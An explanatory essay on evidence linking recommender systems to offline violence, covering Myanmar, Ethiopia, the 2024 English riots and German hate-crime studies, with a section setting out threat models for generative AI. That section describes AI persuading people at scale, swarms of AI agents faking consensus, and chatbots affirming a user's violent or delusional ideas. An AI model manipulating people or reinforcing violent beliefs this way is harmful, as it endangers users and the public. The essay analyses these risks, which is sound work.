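# What research on recommender systems and violence shows about the risk of mass persuasion by AI

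## The causal chain from recommendation to violence

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting what that user will engage with. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all use one. Since the late 2010s, critics have argued that these systems help cause offline violence, meaning physical attacks on people or property rather than hostile posts or attitudes. The best-known case is Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook before the army's campaign of killing and expulsion in 2017.

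Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents, brought the charge to a wide public in October 2021, when she told the US Senate that ranking posts by engagement was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in places like Ethiopia (CNN, 2021). Later that month she told a British parliamentary committee that Myanmar and Ethiopia were "the opening chapters". She said engagement ranking favours divisive and extreme posts and concentrates them on a small part of the population (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). So a company can truthfully report that hate makes up a tiny share of all content while a few per cent of its users see a great deal of it. She called this a side effect of other choices and did not accuse Facebook of wanting it.

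Barrett, Jackson and Hendrix (2024) make a weaker claim in *'We Want You To Be A Proud Boy'*. After reviewing more than 400 studies, they concluded that extremists use social media to facilitate political violence, but that the platforms are not its only or main cause. The features they blame include Facebook's groups and Instagram's comments as well as TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Thomas Zeitzoff, a political scientist they interviewed, accepted that there is an effect and thought the open question was how large it is.

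People now draw lessons from this history for artificial intelligence. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, cite the incitement against the Rohingya and warn that AI companies may repeat the mistakes of social media with graver results. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* makes a similar argument. But one can worry about persuasive AI without accepting the precedent. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the AI safety community, treats the danger as serious but calls the effects of persuasion on existing social media "probably overblown".

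### How engagement ranking works

Recommendation software can use engagement to choose between two posts because every post a user sees yields an immediate signal: the user clicks, comments, keeps watching or scrolls past. Platforms want revenue and returning users, but those goals don't help the software make that choice at a given moment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and he argues that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different.

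The process starts with a pool of candidate posts. A quick filter cuts everything available down to a few hundred. A statistical model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. It relies mostly on past behaviour, and the question it answers is roughly how similar users engaged with similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company's engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

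score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

Finally it sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

The companies' descriptions match this outline. Meta says Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models, along with surveys that ask whether a post was worth the user's time. It also says the feed pushes down posts it predicts to be problematic. The code that X (2026) released in May draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the platform at large, predicts 15 kinds of action, and combines the predictions using the formula above. Blocking, muting or reporting an author carries a negative weight.

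This example uses invented weights and predictions to show how the weights can affect which post a user sees. Suppose the user's feed has room for one more post, and the candidates are a notice about road repairs and an angry rumour about a crime by a minority.

| Reaction | Weight | Road repairs: expected reactions per 1,000 views | Angry rumour: expected reactions per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
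| Like | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| "Angry" emoji | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Comment | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **18** | **32** |

The notice draws nine reactions and the rumour six, so the notice would rank higher if every reaction counted equally. With these weights, the rumour ranks well ahead. It would still lead, by 22 to 18, if the engineers set the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero, because angry posts also attract comments. Nobody in this example chose to promote hostility, and the software measures only reactions.

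Facebook's real weights have followed a similar course. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised a Washington Post investigation, in 2017 the company began counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. One employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts. When Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Reason (2021) objected that the press had made too much of "angry". On that reading, the formula rewarded strong feeling of any kind, since "love" also carried extra weight and users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry".

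Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that in 2018 Facebook counted a reshare as much as 30 likes when ranking posts. In 2020 it cut the figure to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to be harmful. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that divisive posts gained from the change, though he says the leaked documents are not enough to tell. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, recounts that Twitter weighted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, according to a file the company released in 2023.

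None of these numbers measures how much extra hostile material anyone saw, which requires a comparison. Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from ranking, compared with a stated alternative, usually a chronological feed with the newest posts on top. The result depends on which alternative is chosen, and Narayanan points out that a chronological feed is also a ranking rule and not a neutral one.

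### The links in the chain

The claim that ranking causes violence combines several claims. A person has access to a platform and encounters hostile content there. Ranking shows them more of it than they would otherwise have seen. The extra exposure changes what they believe, what they think others will accept, or whom they can act with. That change leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

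People arguing about social media and violence often confuse access to a platform, exposure to hatred on it, and ranking by a recommender. Access to Facebook includes private messages, groups, event pages and news as well as a ranked feed, and many people with access see little hatred. Those who do see it may have looked for it or received it from a friend. A post can also go viral without ranking if enough people pass it on, and until 2016 posts on Twitter spread almost entirely this way. WhatsApp groups show messages in the order members send them, so a mob that gathers through one has used social media without a recommender choosing what its members read.

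Researchers distinguish three ways that people or their circumstances might change between exposure and an attack. Daniel Karell describes them in *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

Persuasion is a change in what a person believes or wants. For example, a man with no quarrel with his Muslim neighbours reads for months that they are dangerous, comes to believe it, and becomes willing to hurt them. Coordination means helping people who already hold a view to find one another and act together. In this case, a man who already hates his neighbours learns that others do too and that they will meet at the mosque at nine. Norm change is a change in what people think others accept, without a change in their own view. Here, a man who has kept his hatred to himself concludes from what he sees online that the town would approve of an attack. Haugen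 relied on this last idea in her account to the UK Parliament committee. She said that people in a large group learn which opinions are acceptable by watching who gets shouted down, and that hatred comes to look normal when it is the subject.

Crystal (2023), in *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech*, uses slightly different categories: persuasion, the activation of people who already hold dangerous views, and coordination together with direct incitement. She adds surveillance, in which a government uses a platform to find and punish its critics. Surveillance can lead to violence without changing anyone's mind and without any ranking of content.

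A survey of attitudes can detect persuasion but will miss coordination, because coordination doesn't change people's opinions. Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the others. An audit may show that a feed promotes angry posts without showing whether any reader acted on them. A study may find more attacks where more people use Facebook, as the German studies of hate crime do, but not establish whether ranking contributed. Negative results are limited in the same way, since a change to the feed that doesn't affect users' opinions may still affect whom they meet.

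Karell's SSRC essay explains why researchers seldom observe the whole chain at once. Attacks are rare compared with the number of people who read extreme content, which makes general patterns hard to find. Police and newspapers record where an attack took place, but almost nobody outside the companies knows where people were when they read a given post. Researchers therefore often started with known attackers and worked backwards through their accounts, which Karell thinks drew attention towards coordination.

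### Terms for measuring cause and effect

Saying that ranking caused an attack means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the ranking, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers need a substitute for it, whatever method they use.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to one feed or another by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. The method assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, but Narayanan stresses that this assumption fails for collective harms. If half the users in a town get a calmer feed and a riot breaks out, both halves live through the riot, so comparing them may show no effect.

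A natural experiment estimates a cause's effect by using an accident of timing or place, such as an internet outage, instead of random assignment. The estimate is reliable only if the accident happened for reasons unrelated to the violence. An outage that a government ordered because it feared a riot would be a poor natural experiment.

Researchers often analyse such accidents using difference-in-differences. Suppose a platform happens to arrive in some towns and not in others. Attacks per 100,000 people rise from 4 to 7 a year in the towns that get it, and from 3 to 4 in the rest. The rise of 1 in the towns without the platform is the best guess at how much attacks would have risen anyway in the towns that got it. Subtracting it from their rise of 3 leaves an estimated effect of 2 attacks per 100,000 people a year. This estimate depends on the assumption that attacks would have risen by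 the same amount in both groups without the platform.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between groups as assigned, including people who did not comply. Suppose researchers give 1,000 users a chronological feed, 400 switch back at once, and the average hostility score for all 1,000 ends up 3 points lower than in the comparison group. The intention-to-treat effect, which here measures the effect of offering the feed, is a 3-point reduction. If the whole change came from the 600 users who kept the feed, it lowered their scores by an average of 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points.

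Studies measure hostility, trust and partisanship on scales with no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD). Dividing an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, makes it comparable with effects on other scales. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), for example, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed's tweets expressed 0.24 SD more animosity towards political opponents. If such ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed was more hostile than about 59 per cent of those in the chronological feed. If the feeds did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent.

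Percentage points are simpler but cause as much confusion. If support for a violent act rises from 10 per cent to 12 per cent, the increase is 2 percentage points, or 20 per cent of the former level.

### Five threat models for generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video. Chatbots, its conversational form, differ from recommenders in ways that alter the causal chain. A chatbot writes the content itself, while a recommender selects from what other people have posted. Carozza and Nossel apply this difference to responsibility, noting that arguments over social media mostly concern what users may post, while arguments over chatbots concern what the company's product tells the user. A chatbot also replies, so it can answer an objection or agree with a suspicion as soon as the user voices it. It usually talks to one person at a time, so the user doesn't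 see hundreds of other people cheering a message, as a Facebook user can, unless someone has used the software to fake a crowd. AI-generated posts on social media are a mixed case, since they still spread through groups, reshares and ranked feeds.

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and to whom. At least five are in use for generative AI, and people who warn of "AI manipulation" may mean any of them.

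Mass persuasion by AI means shifting the opinions of a large population through messages or conversation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly describes the risk as large-scale shifts in public attitudes on critical topics. The usual argument that AI adds something new is that it can tailor persuasion to each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that propaganda has to appeal broadly, whereas a model with information about one user's values and weaknesses can fit its case to them.

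Inciting violence does not require changing many people's opinions when hostility between groups is already high. AI-made content, such as a forged video of an atrocity, increases violence in these settings.

AI is a coordination aid when it helps hostile groups organise or simulates a crowd that seems to agree with them. The simulated crowd works by changing norms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms" of AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word for several agents that have lasting identities, share information, adapt to responses and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. It adds that the components are already emerging, but wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms remains unproven.

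In individual reinforcement, a chatbot affirms one user's violent or delusional ideas over long conversations, and that user may then act on them.

The risk from control of a shared system is that an owner or government could tilt a feed or assistant that very many people use by default. Even a slight tilt could reach all of them. Recommenders and chatbots both raise this worry, and X combines the two because its ranking model derives from the chatbot Grok. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the platform's code openly showed a preference for posts by its owner, Elon Musk. He considers the newer release less transparent than it looks, because a trained model now selects the posts.

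## Case investigations: Myanmar, Ethiopia and the 2024 riots in England

In a case investigation, investigators start with violence that has already happened and look for its causes in posts, company documents and witness accounts. The accusation that Facebook's ranking contributed to deaths rests largely on such investigations, especially those of Myanmar.

### Hatred on Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began what they called "clearance operations" in the north of Rakhine State. They killed thousands of Rohingya, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, over 80 per cent of the Rohingya living in the area, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In March 2018 the chair of a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission's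 final report, a year after the operations began, more cautiously called the role "significant" and noted that for most users in Myanmar Facebook was the internet. In it, the mission asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that the company could not supply country-specific figures on hate speech.

Much of the hatred came from the state. On 1 September 2017 the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that "our country has no Rohingya race", and by the end of the year his page had more than 1.3 million followers. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Amnesty International, found that hundreds of soldiers had also set up fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts at the hours when most people were online. UN investigators who studied 43 pages from the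 second half of 2017 also concluded that the army had run a secret, coordinated network, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

Posts like these can be evidence of a crime without causing it, because a general's post can reveal what he planned even if it changed no reader's mind. Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) points out that the UN mission relied partly on a Facebook statement in its findings on the army's intent.

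Civilians joined in, including a meteorologist with 1.5 million followers who urged people to secure the country's "west gate" against a common enemy. By August 2018 his post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and some of the comments called for the "eradication" of the Rohingya. The UN mission found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims. Many people clearly saw such content, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the audience came from ranking, since a man with 1.5 million followers would also reach many people through a chronological feed.

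People also organised on Facebook. Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, used it to build hundreds of local chapters, recruit members, raise money and arrange protests, according to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), an account by Myanmar digital rights activists. The movement campaigned for four laws on race and religion, including one on interfaith marriage, which all passed in 2015. The activists think hostility to Muslims came to seem normal once the army and politicians had endorsed the campaign. So any persuasion in Myanmar happened alongside coordination and changing norms, and a movement can do much of its organising through groups and event pages without a ranked feed.

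In two episodes the link from messages to attacks is fairly direct. In July 2014 a nationalist monk, Wirathu, shared a false rumour that two Muslim tea-shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee, and added that "all Burmans must be ready". Four days of rioting left two people dead, and the authorities blocked Facebook in the city. In September 2017 two chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of a coming Muslim attack and Muslims of a coming Buddhist one. Mobs attacked Muslim houses, shops and a mosque in two towns. People forward chain messages themselves, so Facebook's ranking was not involved in this second episode, although Victoire Rio, an activist who followed it closely, believes the senders may have found their recipients through religious Facebook groups.

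The evidence on what Facebook knew is much firmer. Activists briefed its executives on hate speech in 2012 and again in 2013. In 2015 an employee at its headquarters asked a visitor, Matt Schissler, whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* records that in May 2014 the company had one reviewer who read Burmese. At the election of November 2015 it had four for 7.5 million users in Myanmar, or almost two million users per reviewer. The UN mission reported a post whose commenters were calling for a man's death four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. In November 2018 the company conceded that it had not been "doing enough" to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

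That admission concerns moderation, the removal of posts that break the rules. There is less evidence on whether the software also promoted those posts to more people.

### The evidence on ranking

The UN mission did not look into ranking. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked. Amnesty tried to fill this gap with interviews and the internal papers Haugen had leaked.

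The earliest sign of trouble dates from 2014. Facebook supported Panzagar, or "flower speech", an activist campaign against hate speech, with stickers that users could put on hateful posts, carrying messages such as "Think before you share". According to Schissler, Facebook's software counted each sticker as one more person enjoying the post, so the stickers made hateful posts more popular. An engagement formula could easily have this effect. In the previous section's invented example, where a comment has a weight of 10, three protest stickers per thousand views would raise the angry rumour's score from 32 to 62 if the software treated them as comments. But the activists inferred the effect from what they saw on the platform, and nobody has published a count of the extra views.

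The leaked papers confirm the mechanism. In a memo of December 2019, a Facebook employee wrote that a comment expressing hatred of a post could count in the post's favour. The memo also mentions experiments in which the company removed the models that predict what a user will share, and misinformation and hate fell by the company's measures. This is better evidence than the sticker story because the company compared results with and without part of its ranking system. But it is evidence about exposure, and the employee did not claim to know the effects of exposure in a country like Myanmar, writing "The honest answer is we don't know" about what happens when content goes viral where people already believe the worst about an ethnic minority.

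Some figures in other papers are less conclusive than they sound. According to a 2016 presentation, Facebook's own recommendations led to 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups, but the underlying research looked at large political groups in Germany. A document from November 2020 does concern Myanmar. It reports that a video by Wirathu, whom Facebook had banned two years earlier, got over 70 per cent of its views from "chaining", in which the next video starts automatically when one ends. Amnesty International reasonably cites this as an example of active amplification. But the figure is much less alarming beside another in the same document, which puts chaining at 53 per cent of all the time people in Myanmar spent on video. Views and time are only roughly comparable, but the two percentages suggest that Wirathu's video depended on autoplay somewhat more than an ordinary video did.

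The 2020 document also dates from three years after the killings. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* includes later evidence from publishers of disinformation in Myanmar, who said that more than 90 per cent of their views in 2022 came from Facebook's amplification rather than from followers or shares. Given how the formula worked, it is reasonable to suppose that ranking favoured hateful posts in 2017 as well, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. When Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from spreading such hatred, Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

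### What "substantially contributed" means

Amnesty International concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered. Amnesty draws on UN principles and OECD guidance for this standard, which is used to decide when a company owes victims a remedy. A company contributes to a harm if its activities cause the harm in combination with the activities of others, or if they "cause, facilitate or incentivise" someone else to cause the harm. The contribution must be more than minor or trivial. Relevant factors may include how far the company raised the risk, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and whether anything it did reduced the danger.

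Amnesty's evidence on foresight and precautions is strong. The warnings went on for five years, and the company responded mainly with translated rules, a reporting tool and the stickers. But these two questions are about blame. A company that ignored ten warnings behaved worse than one that received none, even if the software of each helped to kill the same number of people.

The remaining question is whether ranking raised the risk of violence. Amnesty reasons from the mechanism, arguing that ranking delivered hateful posts to the people most likely to respond to them, in a country where Facebook had few rivals as a source of news. It also cites scholarship on how dehumanising language prepares people for atrocities, a study of radio in the Rwandan genocide, and witness accounts. An aid worker who had been in Myanmar in 2017 recalled that people "saw the vilest content the most". He could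 describe the feeds of that year, but no one in the country had a differently ranked feed to compare them with.

A company can meet the standard by facilitating a crime, even if the perpetrators would have committed it without the company's help. Amnesty's finding is therefore compatible with ranking having had either a large or a small effect on the number of deaths. The consultants Facebook hired to assess its record in Myanmar wrote in 2018 that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

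### An army that needed no persuading

New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018) argues that Facebook's effect was small. The security forces planned and carried out the killings of 2017, which were not riots by people enraged by false news. The forces killed at least 6,700 Rohingya, and the worst violence took place in areas where up to 91 per cent of the inhabitants had been Rohingya, far from most of the people sharing hateful posts.

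The army had also driven out Rohingya before Facebook existed, more than 200,000 to Bangladesh in 1978 and nearly 250,000 from Rakhine in 1991, with the same kinds of killing, torture and rape. Newspapers and broadcasters vilified the Rohingya too. In 2016 a state-backed paper alluded to them as "detestable human fleas". On this account, Facebook was another outlet for views that were already mainstream.

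Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The UN Human Rights Council's mission judged that the army's tactics were too consistent to have occurred without a unified command. During a wave of communal violence in Rakhine in 2012, a crowd of about 300 stopped a bus and beat ten Muslim passengers to death. The International Crisis Group thought online rhetoric was unlikely to have been decisive in that wave of violence because so few people had internet access.

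Activity on Facebook surged just before the army's operation of 2017. Raymond Serrato, a researcher, analysed 15,000 posts from a group of Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions tripled on 24 and 25 August, the days when Rohingya militants attacked government forces. The attack set off the army's operation and would have set off angry posts as well. The surge and the killings may therefore share a cause without one having led to the other, so the surge is not clear evidence against New America's position.

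New America's argument can be disputed. The UN mission found that militias, monks, politicians and "militant 'civilian' groups" took part in the crimes or assisted them, and such people could have been open to influence. Soldiers used Facebook too. On 26 August 2017, an infantryman wrote to his 5,000 followers about "Muslim dogs". Rio concedes that one can hardly tie the events in Rakhine to particular posts, but she argues that years of propaganda on Facebook explain the public's overwhelming support for the army. The army presumably cared about that support, since it kept hundreds of people at work on Facebook.

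The expulsions of 1978 and 1991 suggest that the generals would have attacked even if there had been less hateful material on Facebook, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. New America therefore has the stronger argument about the decision to attack, but it is less convincing about everything else. Its claim that hateful messages would have reached millions offline, "perhaps just as quickly and effectively", is a guess, and the riots in Mandalay show that a rumour on Facebook could start violence that no general had ordered.

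### A statistical test using mobile coverage

In *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024), the economist Tuuli Tähtinen uses data from the whole country to examine whether ethnic conflict was more likely or more intense where people could access Facebook.

She used mobile phone coverage as a proxy for Facebook access. This proxy suits Myanmar unusually well because most people there went online by phone, mainly through the Facebook app. In most countries, a new phone mast brings the whole internet, so a researcher can't separate the effects of social media from those of news sites, email and other services.

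On average, she found no association between access and a higher probability or intensity of conflict. In the region of the Rohingya crisis, however, access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict, evidence she calls suggestive.

The average result changed between versions of the study. In a working paper, Tähtinen (2021) reported that access to social media had reduced conflict on average, and described the design as identifying a causal effect. The 2024 abstract omits the reduction and describes only an association, so it would be unwise to cite her study as proof that Facebook reduced conflict in most of Myanmar. The regional pattern appears in both versions, with signs of harm where hostility was already high. This pattern fits the threat model of incitement in a tense setting better than it fits mass persuasion, but it is based on a single crisis in a region that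 differed from the others in many ways besides its phone signal.

Mobile coverage is also an imperfect measure of Facebook use. Some people within range of a mast have no phone, while people outside it may travel to a town to use Facebook. Suppose half the population uses Facebook in places with coverage and a fifth does in places without, a difference of 30 percentage points. If universal use would raise the yearly chance of conflict by 10 points compared with no use, and the effect grows in proportion to use, then comparing the two kinds of place would show a rise of only 3 points. An effect that small is hard to detect among the other causes of conflict.

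A mast also lets people make ordinary calls. Villagers can warn one another of an attack, and armed groups can coordinate one. Witnesses can report an attack to a journalist, so more incidents may be recorded even if no more occur. Bergren et al. (2017) had used mobile coverage in Myanmar to study whether phones made ethnic groups more likely to fight the state, which is very different from the state's attack on the Rohingya.

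The main difficulty in applying this method to 2017 is that it looks for an effect where people have access. A soldier may have read hateful posts for years in a barracks elsewhere before his unit went to Rakhine. A general in the capital may have concluded from the national mood that he could expel the Rohingya without consequences for himself. If Facebook worked in either of these ways, it raised the danger in villages both with and without a signal, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Coverage also measures only access, so neither a null result nor a positive one would establish whether the ranking system contributed to the violence.

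### Ethiopia: posts about one man

The best-known case in Ethiopia is the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. During the 2020–2022 war in the northern region of Tigray, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Users called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly, according to Amnesty's 2023 report on Ethiopia, cited in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first of these posts, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

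His son, Abrham Meareg, says the posts included his father's home address and photographs of him, and that Facebook did nothing when he repeatedly asked it to take them down. Meareg, Fisseha Tekle of Amnesty International and the Katiba Institute are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred in Ethiopia during the war. Meareg filed the suit in 2022, and *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that the court had still not heard it by late August 2026. Meta has argued that courts outside the United States should not consider the case, according to *Meta "drag their feet" on incitement in Africa, says South African regulator* (2025) by Foxglove, a non-profit that supports Meareg. The case was due back before Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026.

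The link between posts and killing looks more direct here than in Rakhine. If the son's account is right, the posts identified the professor as a target and gave his location to people who already hated Tigrayans. That is closer to coordination than to persuasion, and removing the posts promptly might have saved him. The allegation about ranking is harder to assess because, in a town where people knew the professor, the posts could have reached his killers through a friend, a group or a conversation in the street. Mass media could have been another route, since ACCORD's *The Interaction of Mass Media and Social Media in Fuelling Ethnic Violence* describes the two fuelling violence together in Ethiopia. Meta's records might show how many users in Bahir Dar saw the posts because software had recommended them, and the claimants could ask for those records if the case comes to trial.

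### The riots in England in 2024

In July 2024 an attacker stabbed three girls to death in Southport, a town in north-west England. Users of X, TikTok and Facebook immediately began to identify him falsely as "Ali al-Shakati", a Muslim migrant. The police announced that the suspect was a local 17-year-old, but the false claim kept circulating, and riots broke out in several cities.

In *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, Manzi and Rose (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, describe how far the material spread. Laurence Fox, an actor turned activist, called for the permanent removal of Islam from Britain in a post that drew over 850,000 views within 48 hours of the attack. The use of anti-Muslim slurs on X more than doubled in ten days. Anti-Muslim hate rose by 276 per cent in British far-right channels on the messaging service Telegram.

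Those increases are weak evidence about recommender systems, because the murder of three children would have angered people whatever feed they used. The observation about TikTok is more relevant. Its search function suggested the query "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" long after the police had contradicted the story, so it offered a falsehood to users who had not necessarily looked for it. Manzi and Rose write only that X's ranking "may" favour posts from paying accounts, and that the platforms' failures "may have significantly contributed" to the violence.

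In *The X factor*, Lopes Buarque (2026) tried to measure X's part. She and a colleague collected by hand every post that two verified accounts made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. One account belonged to a far-right party. The other, of unknown origin, presented itself as a news outlet and was among the first to share false information about the attacker. They compared each post's views with its likes, shares and comments, and concluded that X had amplified posts with images of racist conspiracy theories roughly 30 per cent more than other posts.

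This is not algorithmic amplification in the usual sense, because the analysis had no other feed for comparison. Suppose two posts each get 1,000 likes, but one has 100,000 views and the other 130,000. X may have ranked the second post higher, or more of its viewers may have been unwilling to like it publicly, or other websites may have linked to it. View and like counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The analysis also covered only two accounts, at least one of them notorious for this kind of content, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole platform.

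The study is more valuable for its record of AI-generated images, since the riots were an early test of such images in a tense setting. One of the accounts published 39 posts with AI-generated images illustrating racist conspiracy theories. Many showed Muslim men as sexual predators waiting for white girls. After the murders, the images shifted towards white British heroes facing Muslim migrants. On average, these posts got nearly three times as many views and reactions as other content.

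The posts with AI images also differed from the others in subject, so we can't conclude that AI tripled the audience. An inflammatory subject might have drawn as many views with a photograph or a cartoon. One of the AI-image posts had 11 million views as of October 2024, two months after the riots ended, but that figure doesn't show how many people saw the picture while it could still have led anyone to riot. The falsehood that gave the rioters their target was an invented name, which anyone could have typed without AI. In this case, generative AI supplied pictures for a story that was already spreading without it.

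Lopes Buarque describes Telegram as mostly a tool for organising, which rioters used to find one another and agree on targets, while X spread the false news and conspiracy theories. Making X's ranked feed less inflammatory might therefore have left much of the organising untouched. Outsiders have little chance to find out under British law. As Manzi and Rose note, the Online Safety Act does not provide for independent audits of recommender systems, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act provides for limited ones.

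### How much would have happened anyway

Investigators can show that hatred was present on a platform, describe how the software would spread it, and prove that the company knew. They have done all three for Myanmar. Finding more posts or warnings there would strengthen the case against Facebook's conduct, but it would not help estimate how many attacks would have happened under a different feed.

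Estimating that number requires comparing places or periods that were alike except in what people saw, and the companies have created some. Facebook has emergency settings, known to its staff as "break the glass" measures, that switch off or weaken parts of its ranking and recommendation systems. It used them in the United States around the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In Myanmar it stopped the chaining of videos after discovering how Wirathu's videos had spread, though Amnesty International found no sign that it had taken any such step there before the killings of 2017. Each use has a date and a country, so the company could compare what users saw, and what happened around them, before and after the change. The comparison would need care because Facebook uses these settings when it expects trouble.

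Outside researchers do not have those records, so they have had to find other comparisons. Some have used the range of radio transmitters in Rwanda or Myanmar's 2021 internet shutdown, and others have compared German towns with heavier and lighter Facebook use.

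## Natural experiments on social media use and hate crime

Towns where many people use a social network differ from other towns in age, wealth, politics and the size of their minority populations, and any of these differences could affect hate crime. Economists studying Germany, the United States and Russia have used natural experiments to try to separate the effect of social media from the effects of these differences.

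### Refugees and Facebook in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. The Amadeu Antonio Foundation, a non-profit, and Pro Asyl, a refugee rights group, recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), the working paper of a study published in 2021, assigns each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks.

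They measured online hostility to refugees using the Facebook page of the AfD (Alternative for Germany), a far-right party. Anyone could post there, and the party, unlike its rivals, set no rules of conduct. They counted the weekly posts containing the German word for refugee, which averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. They also looked up by hand where the page's users lived, and found locations for 39,632 of the 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something, or about three per 10,000 inhabitants in the average municipality.

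Neither measure is much use alone. In weeks with more posts there were more attacks, but the attacks may have prompted the posts, or a news story may have prompted both. Towns with AfD page users had more attacks too, but they may simply have had more people who hated refugees. Müller and Schwarz therefore multiplied the two measures and estimated an equation that, without its control variables, looks like this:

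attacks per refugee = β × (AfD page users per inhabitant × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect

The town effect controls for anything constant about a town, such as a long-established neo-Nazi scene, and the week effect controls for anything that raises attacks everywhere at once. β then measures whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD page users when the page has more posts about refugees.

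Müller and Schwarz illustrate the size of the effect by comparing Bochum and Hannover, which are about one standard deviation apart in AfD page users. From a quiet week to one with 123 more posts, attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers rise by 0.013 more in the city with more users. That difference is about 35 per cent of the average municipality's weekly rate of 0.038 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers.

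The data give little support to some of the obvious alternative explanations. Once the equation includes AfD page users, attacks do not rise significantly more in towns with more AfD voters during weeks with more posts about refugees. Posts on the same page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union do not predict attacks on refugees. Adding 29 characteristics of the towns, from newspaper sales to wartime deportations of Jews, lowers β by about a quarter.

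### What the outages add

These checks don't rule out one other explanation. People who use the AfD's page may be unusually ready to attack refugees, and television news about refugees may set them off whether or not they look at Facebook. Internet outages help to test this because they cut off Facebook while a town's residents and the national news stay the same. If television is responsible, attacks should still rise during outages in weeks when anger at refugees is high, but if Facebook is responsible, the extra rise should disappear. Outages also help to test whether attacks cause posts, since in that case losing the internet would reduce posting but not attacks.

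Müller and Schwarz used fault reports from internet customers on a German technology site to identify 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. Local users posted and commented less on the AfD page in those weeks, so mobile phones had not made up for the loss. They also found eight weeks when Facebook had major failures across Germany. The link between online anger and attacks disappeared during both kinds of outage. Attacks were about 70 per cent lower than average during the local outages and about 40 per cent lower in the weeks when Facebook failed.

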